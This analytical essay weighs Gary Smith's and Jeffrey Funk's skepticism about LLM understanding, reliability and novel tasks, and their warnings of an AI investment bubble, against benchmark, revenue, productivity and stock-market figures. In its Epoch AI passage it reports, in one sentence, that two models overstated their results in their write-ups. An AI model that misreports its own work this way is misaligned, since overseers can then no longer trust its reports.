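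The Othello result is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models contain only word statistics. Smith could still reply that a model that has worked out the board from a list of moves has never seen one. Whether that matters depends on what "understand" means, which chatbot tests cannot settle.

Reliability is a separate question from understanding, and it can be tested. A pocket calculator understands nothing and is better at arithmetic than people are. Mitchell makes a similar point in Quanta about AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins: nobody knows exactly what associations it relies on, but they seem to work. She adds that people have more reason to trust a right answer if the system reached it for the right reason. Understanding would be one reason to expect good answers in new cases, but Smith goes further and treats its absence as proof that the answers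 will be bad.

### Training on results that a computer can check

Smith describes reasoning models much as he describes post-training in general. He says people have trained these LLMs to break a problem into steps, which he calls following instructions. For example, if half of 100 objects are circles and half of the circles are blue, the model first works out that there are 50 circles and then that 25 are blue.

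This account again leaves out rewards for checkable results. Smith comes closest to discussing them in *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water* (Mind Matters, 2025), where he mentions rewards for good answers found by trial and error. He argues there that an LLM would need separate training for each question because it wouldn't know how to apply a correct answer to a different case.

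Smith's own Monty Hall test counts against this, since ChatGPT applied the same method to four, five and ten doors. Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because trainers could not have supplied the answer to a problem nobody had solved. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in a single attempt.

Subbarao Khambhampati of Arizona State University, whom Quanta also interviewed, accepts that the models work but doubts that they reason as people do. He thinks they absorb enough examples of good steps to piece together a plausible solution, which a person or program can then verify. When his laboratory replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, the model's accuracy on a formal reasoning task did not fall. This supports Smith's doubts about "reasoning", but not his claim that LLMs can answer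 only what their trainers anticipated.

The murder trial is a better example for Smith because a computer can check a proof, but nobody can rerun a trial to find out whether the client should have taken the plea. Researchers could still ask lawyers and LLMs to estimate the probability of conviction in many such cases and score both against the verdicts. Smith reports no such comparison, so his confidence that the lawyer would do better than the LLM rests on his premise about understanding.

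### Novel tasks since March 2025

In *Yes, the AI Stock Bubble Is a Bubble* (Mind Matters, 2025), Smith wrote that LLMs are "inherently unreliable when confronted with tasks that are novel". The performance of later models has been a hard test of this claim.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) tests models in interactive environments that they have to work out for themselves. At launch, people could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Developers had eight months to prepare, so the type of test was no longer new, but Smith's argument gave no reason to expect such a rise.

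A result from December is more clearly novel. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules for transforming the points of a space, here one with infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point alone, into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, describes mathematicians' fear and excitement after AI proved the Navier-Stokes theorem and many other conjectures.

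The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, with fixed rules or clean data. He would not extend this to science in general, where scientists must also agree on what counts as data.

An experiment by the research group Epoch AI gives Smith some support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, showing the unwarranted confidence Smith has complained of since 2022. The models fell short even though experiments could measure success on this task.

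Smith's claim is therefore wrong as a general rule about novel tasks. Models can now solve some problems that no human expert had solved, but they still fail at others that people have solved. A user who cannot check the answer may not know whether their problem is one the model can solve.

### Funk's objection to a 50 percent success rate

The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In Mind Matters' *AI Hype Explodes Again*, Funk objects that 50 percent accuracy is unacceptable in almost every job. He calculates that even if errors halved every year, reaching 99.95 percent would take ten years, and he doesn't expect errors to fall that fast. His arithmetic is right, and at the same rate, reaching 99 percent would take a little under six years.

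But a model with a five-hour time horizon fails at about half of the tasks of that length, and at fewer of the shorter ones. METR also publishes horizons at 80 percent success, beginning with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best model at that time had a horizon of about an hour at 50 percent and about 15 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the five-hour figure that Funk discusses, had an 80 percent horizon of only about half an hour. The gap between the two horizons had widened, which helps Funk's case.

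His forecast about errors looks too pessimistic, however. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months. The 2025 model succeeded 80 percent of the time, or with odds of 4 to 1, on tasks a quarter as long as its 50 percent horizon. If odds still improve in that proportion, a model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed at a one-hour task with odds of about 27 to 1, an error rate of roughly 4 percent. If the gap between its 50 and 80 percent horizons is as wide as Opus 4.5's, the error rate would be about 12 percent. Halving errors yearly from 50 percent would have left about 16 percent after the same 20 months. This is a rough extrapolation, since METR's newer tasks are different and harder, and it provides little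 information about the last few errors in a hundred.

How much those last errors matter depends on who is using the model. Smith often says that people who know the answer don't need an LLM, and people who don't know it can't trust one. Gelman replied that many experts don't know the answer but can test one by running code or looking something up. A programmer with a good set of tests can discard a bad attempt and ask for another, but an airline passenger asking a chatbot about bereavement fares usually can't test the answer.

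## Whether AI investment is a bubble: Smith, Funk and the figures since

Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk have warned of an AI bubble since February 2023. They predict that customers will not pay much for LLMs, that the companies selling them will not make lasting profits, and that share prices will crash. Any of these could come true without the others. Customers already pay far more than Smith expected, but lasting profits are still in doubt. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 but did not crash.

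### Intrinsic value and speculation

Smith takes his standard from John Burr Williams's *The Theory of Investment Value* (1938). A share is worth the income it will bring its owner, discounted because that income comes later, much as farmers judge the price of a cow by the milk it will give. Williams wrote that anyone who bought General Motors at its real worth would get a fair return from dividends, even if the price fell the next day and never recovered.

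In his June 2026 essay on Mind Matters, Smith adds a definition of a bubble from the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, in which a sharp rise in price leads people to expect further rises and attracts buyers who want to profit from trading the asset, regardless of what it earns. Smith told Pomona College that such buyers follow the Greater Fool Theory, paying a foolish price because they expect to sell soon to a bigger fool.

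A simplified version of Williams's test gives the profit OpenAI would need to justify the $852 billion at which investors valued it in March 2026. If the profit a company can distribute to its owners grows at a constant rate forever, the company is worth next year's profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a discount rate of 10 percent and growth of 4 percent, OpenAI would need to make 6 percent of $852 billion next year, or about $51 billion. If profits began only in the fifth year, they would have to start at about $75 billion.

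OpenAI's total revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). By then the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The test is sensitive to the assumed growth rate, so these figures are less damning than they look. If profit grew 7 percent a year, a first-year profit of $26 billion would justify the March valuation, although no company can outgrow the economy forever. Smith compares OpenAI's valuation with its losses and doesn't estimate what it might earn later.

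Applying Kindleberger's definition requires evidence about why people buy, which Smith mostly infers from the price. Paul Krugman discussed the question with fellow economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman in November. In the transcript, *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) recalls that bars in the late 1990s showed the business channel CNBC instead of sports. He sees no such popular craze now, and notes that established companies are doing most of the investing. But Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, reports that some early investors in Anthropic sold as soon as its shares rose after their November debut.

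### Bicycles, railroads and Yahoo

Smith thinks AI is following a familiar course, in which a great invention makes early profits, speculators rush in, and too many companies raise too much money. The "safety bicycle" of the late 1800s, with its chain drive and inflatable tires, was a real improvement, but bicycle shares tripled in three months and then collapsed. After the American Civil War, a railroad bubble ended with a quarter of all railroad companies bankrupt.

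During the dot-com bubble in 2000, Yahoo sold for 2,240 times its earnings. Smith calculates that, to justify that price, Yahoo would have had to match Walmart's profits in 2001, earn double Walmart's profits in 2002 and triple in 2003, and keep climbing in the same way forever. The Nasdaq, an index full of internet companies, fell 75 percent over three years, and Yahoo fell 95 percent.

These cases don't show how often a useful invention ruins its investors, because Smith picked inventions he already knew had led to bubbles. He would object to a data miner who did the same. A fairer test would start with a list of major inventions, chosen without regard to what happened to their investors, and count how many led to crashes.

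An AI crash could also leave behind fewer useful assets than earlier crashes did. *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, published in American Affairs in spring 2026, points out that railroad tracks stayed useful after their first owners went bankrupt, whereas AI chips wear out or become obsolete. It puts a chip's useful life at three years and says the big cloud companies spread the cost over five or six, which makes their earnings look $26 billion higher.

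### How Smith's argument changed

In March 2025, Smith wrote on Mind Matters that LLMs were "not useful enough to yield much revenue". OpenAI had lost $5 billion in 2024, when it took in about $2.7 billion from paying subscribers and modest sums from other sources. Smith said he could hardly imagine living without the internet but used ChatGPT only to demonstrate that it wasn't intelligent. Two months earlier, according to Mind Matters' *The AI Bubble*, he had discussed an estimate that generative AI companies needed $600 billion a year to justify the investment in them, a target he thought unattainable.

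By June 2026 Smith was relying on Warren Buffett's description of the "worst sort of business", one that grows fast, needs a lot of capital and earns little or nothing. Buffett was referring to airlines. Smith now included generative AI among technologies that were "wonderful and enduring" even though their investors did badly. He also cited the internet as a precedent, although in 2025 he had contrasted it with AI.

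The shift was gradual. *This year's Super Bowl ads* (Funk and Smith 2026), a MarketWatch article from February, still called the lack of useful and reliable products the core problem, but it also stressed competition from Google and the difficulty of telling LLMs apart. Smith's June essay doesn't mention this change in emphasis. The newer argument is better, since airlines have never lacked passengers. But it also means that strong sales, which would have refuted Smith in 2025, no longer count against him.

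### Revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to the company's securities filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled over the same period. The table gives both companies' results for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's losses are from Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

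| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating result | loss of $10.9 billion | loss of $567 million |
| Operating result, previous quarter | loss of $10.1 billion | profit of $974 million |

Smith was wrong, then, that LLMs would not bring in much revenue. His doubt that customers would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to justify the spending has held up better. The two companies' combined revenue was running at $108 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $600 billion target. Other companies sell AI too, but the target is also out of date because investment has grown. Five big technology companies planned to invest $700 billion in 2026, largely in AI, according to Wolf Street's *AMZN, GOOG, MSFT, META, ORCL Plan $700 Billion in Largely AI-Related Capex*.

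Smith was one of many who underestimated sales. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. Todd counted $100 billion by July. Annualized figures, which project a short period over a whole year, can mislead. In October OpenAI reported about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. But the companies' actual third-quarter revenue supports Todd's conclusion.

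Funk and Smith had based their low expectations partly on a comparison with the dot-com years. In an October 2024 MarketWatch article, summarized in Mind Matters' *Will the AI bubble pop louder than the dot-com bubble?*, they estimated that the internet generated more than $1.5 trillion in 2000, in 2024 dollars, and generative AI less than $10 billion. Mind Matters' *Funk and Smith at MarketWatch* reports that they repeated the comparison on February 12, 2025, with an estimate of $10 billion to $30 billion for AI revenue in 2024.

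Smith and Funk's comparison of AI with the internet was lopsided because they counted computers and everything sold online as internet revenue, but for AI they counted only the AI companies' revenue and left out chips. They also assumed that 361 million internet users each paid $113 a month, when America Online charged about $22. AI revenue in 2024 was still small by any reasonable comparison, but it turned out to be a poor guide to revenue in 2026.

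Funk's book *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* offers a better rule, which is that long-term forecasts about "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) should be consistent with short-term trends. By that rule, a forecaster should become more optimistic about a company's sales if its revenue grows twelvefold in a year.

### The dispute with Cowen over productivity

Revenue shows that customers are buying LLMs, but not that LLMs help them produce more. Smith and Funk disagreed about LLMs' effect on productivity with Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution. In *Why LLMs Are Not Boosting Productivity* (Mind Matters, 2025), they describe Cowen as thinking that LLMs were already very useful and would improve further, but that people's reluctance to use them would slow their effect on growth.

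Smith and Funk replied that Cowen in particular should trust the market. Businesses are free to adopt a technology when its benefits exceed its costs, they argued, so slow adoption suggested that the benefits were small. They cited research on how hybrid corn spread among farmers. They also claimed that AI was reducing growth by taking talent and resources from better uses.

Smith and Funk's appeal to the market now weakens their argument. OpenAI says it gets most of its revenue from businesses, which have been increasing their spending fast. Some of that spending may be experimental or wasted, and many customers have since set limits on it or begun mixing in cheaper Chinese models. The corn example can also be used against them, since hybrid corn took years to spread even though it was clearly better.

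American productivity, or output per hour worked, rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since the late 1940s and above the roughly 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the official release gave no reasons.

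Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), credits AI with a large contribution to productivity growth. He notes that output in information and communications rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. This suggests that AI helped, but companies can also raise output per worker by cutting staff they never needed. Brown accepts that this probably explains earlier cuts. The national figures make it harder to argue that AI is holding the economy back, though nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without it.

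According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), Cowen expected in January 2026 that AI would add only half a percentage point to yearly US growth, because government, healthcare, higher education and nonprofits are slow to change. The slow spread of electricity gives some reason for patience. The San Francisco Fed (2026) dates commercial electric lighting to 1879 and the electric motors that transformed factories to the 1920s, but investors who must repay loans on data centers cannot wait four decades for returns.

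### Profits

Funk and Smith wrote in February 2026 that the more customers LLM companies have, the more money they lose. This is still true of OpenAI, whose operating loss grew by $800 million in the third quarter while its revenue rose by more than $3 billion. The loss shrank relative to revenue, however. OpenAI has forecast $115 billion in cumulative losses before it turns profitable in 2029. Funk and Smith contrast this with Amazon, which had lost about $3 billion in total when it became profitable, and they expect OpenAI's losses to exceed its forecast. At almost $11 billion a quarter, OpenAI's operating losses would pass $115 billion in under three years. This comparison is rough because the original forecast was for cash losses, while operating loss is an accounting measure. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites the Wall Street Journal's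 view that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

Anthropic is an exception, having made an operating profit in the second quarter. It made a loss in the third quarter, but would have made about $1.4 billion without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because of the rising value of notes that holders can convert into shares. Over the year, revenue rose 1,127 percent while computing and infrastructure costs rose 382 percent, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24.

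One profitable quarter proves that an LLM company can cover its costs, but not that it can keep doing so. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Jeong reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of the new capacity will replace expensive short-term contracts, which the company blames for most of its operating loss. But Anthropic will owe the money even if demand is lower than expected.

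Smith's strongest argument for a bubble is that competition will prevent lasting profits. Furman agrees that customers have little reason to stay with one provider. He told Krugman that if you complain to Claude about your bill, it will suggest ChatGPT and help you move your files. He also thinks older models are good enough for most people. Anthropic's filing shows some of this pressure. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but higher usage added about ten times as much, so revenue was still growing.

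American Affairs compares OpenAI with Uber, which lost $33 billion before its cash flow turned positive in 2023. The magazine attributes Uber's recovery to market power, which let it raise fares and cut drivers' pay. If Furman is right about switching, an LLM company would find it much harder to do the same.

### Circular financing and hidden debt

Funk's main addition to the argument is about who pays for AI. OpenAI charges too little to cover what it pays cloud companies for the computing behind every answer. In February 2026, Funk described on Mind Matters how chipmakers such as Nvidia and cloud companies such as Oracle help by investing in OpenAI, which uses the money to buy their products. The supplier then reports a sale that its own money helped to finance. Funk calls this circular financing and thinks it can only put off dealing with the shortfall.

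It also ties the companies' finances together, because if OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers would lose both a customer and an investment. By Funk's figures, OpenAI was losing some $12 billion a quarter but accounted for 45 percent, or about $280 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion in future cloud contracts.

Funk says companies such as Meta, Google and Oracle often borrow for data centers through separate legal entities. Each entity borrows against a long lease and repays lenders from the rent, so the debt stays off the parent company's balance sheet even though the parent may be paying the rent.

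The Bank of England shares much of this concern. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and expected the largest cloud companies to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). These companies can still pay for much of the investment themselves. According to Wolf Street, the five companies that planned to invest $700 billion brought in $575 billion from their operations in 2025, but only $20 billion of that was Oracle's. A failure at OpenAI would therefore probably hurt Oracle more than Google.

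### Share prices and the cost of early warnings

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Anthropic went public later that month at about $1.5 trillion. Within days its shares dropped 12 percent in one session and the Nasdaq lost 3.7 percent. Gary Gensler, former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said AI was "already a bubble" and that the open question was how bad the recession would be.

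These falls are in the direction Smith predicted, but they are far smaller than the dot-com crash and came late for anyone who acted on his first warning. Funk and Smith wrote in Salon's *AI chatbots are having their “tulip mania” moment* (2023) that the AI bubble was "inflating rapidly". The Nasdaq closed at about 11,500 on the day the article appeared, February 21, 2023. It was at 24,187 on December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (December 2026).

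An investor who sold at the first warning therefore missed a gain of about 110 percent, not counting dividends or any interest earned on the cash. The Nasdaq would have to fall by more than half to return to its level that day. A 75 percent fall from the October record, on the scale of the dot-com crash, would take it lower still, to about 6,900. The Nasdaq includes many companies besides AI firms, and Funk and Smith did not tell readers to sell. But they also did not say when the crash would come, which limits the warning's use to an investor.

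Furman made the same mistake with Tesla, which he called a bubble in April 2017, when its market value passed those of Ford and General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars. Its shares have since risen about 2,000 percent, and he says no collapse now could make that call correct. He keeps his savings in a global stock fund, which he admits amounts to a bet that AI is not a bubble. Bernstein, who calls AI "probably a bubble" but expects it to raise productivity substantially, has sold some of his AI-related shares.

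Furman's other reason for caution is that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price. For example, if Anthropic had a 5 percent chance of becoming worth $30 trillion and would otherwise be worth nothing, it would be worth $1.5 trillion today, despite a 95 percent chance of failing. Intrinsic value is an average over possible futures, so Smith cannot show that a share is overpriced just by showing that the company will probably lose money. He could fairly answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 5 percent or 0.5 percent, and that at 0.5 percent the company would be worth $150 billion.
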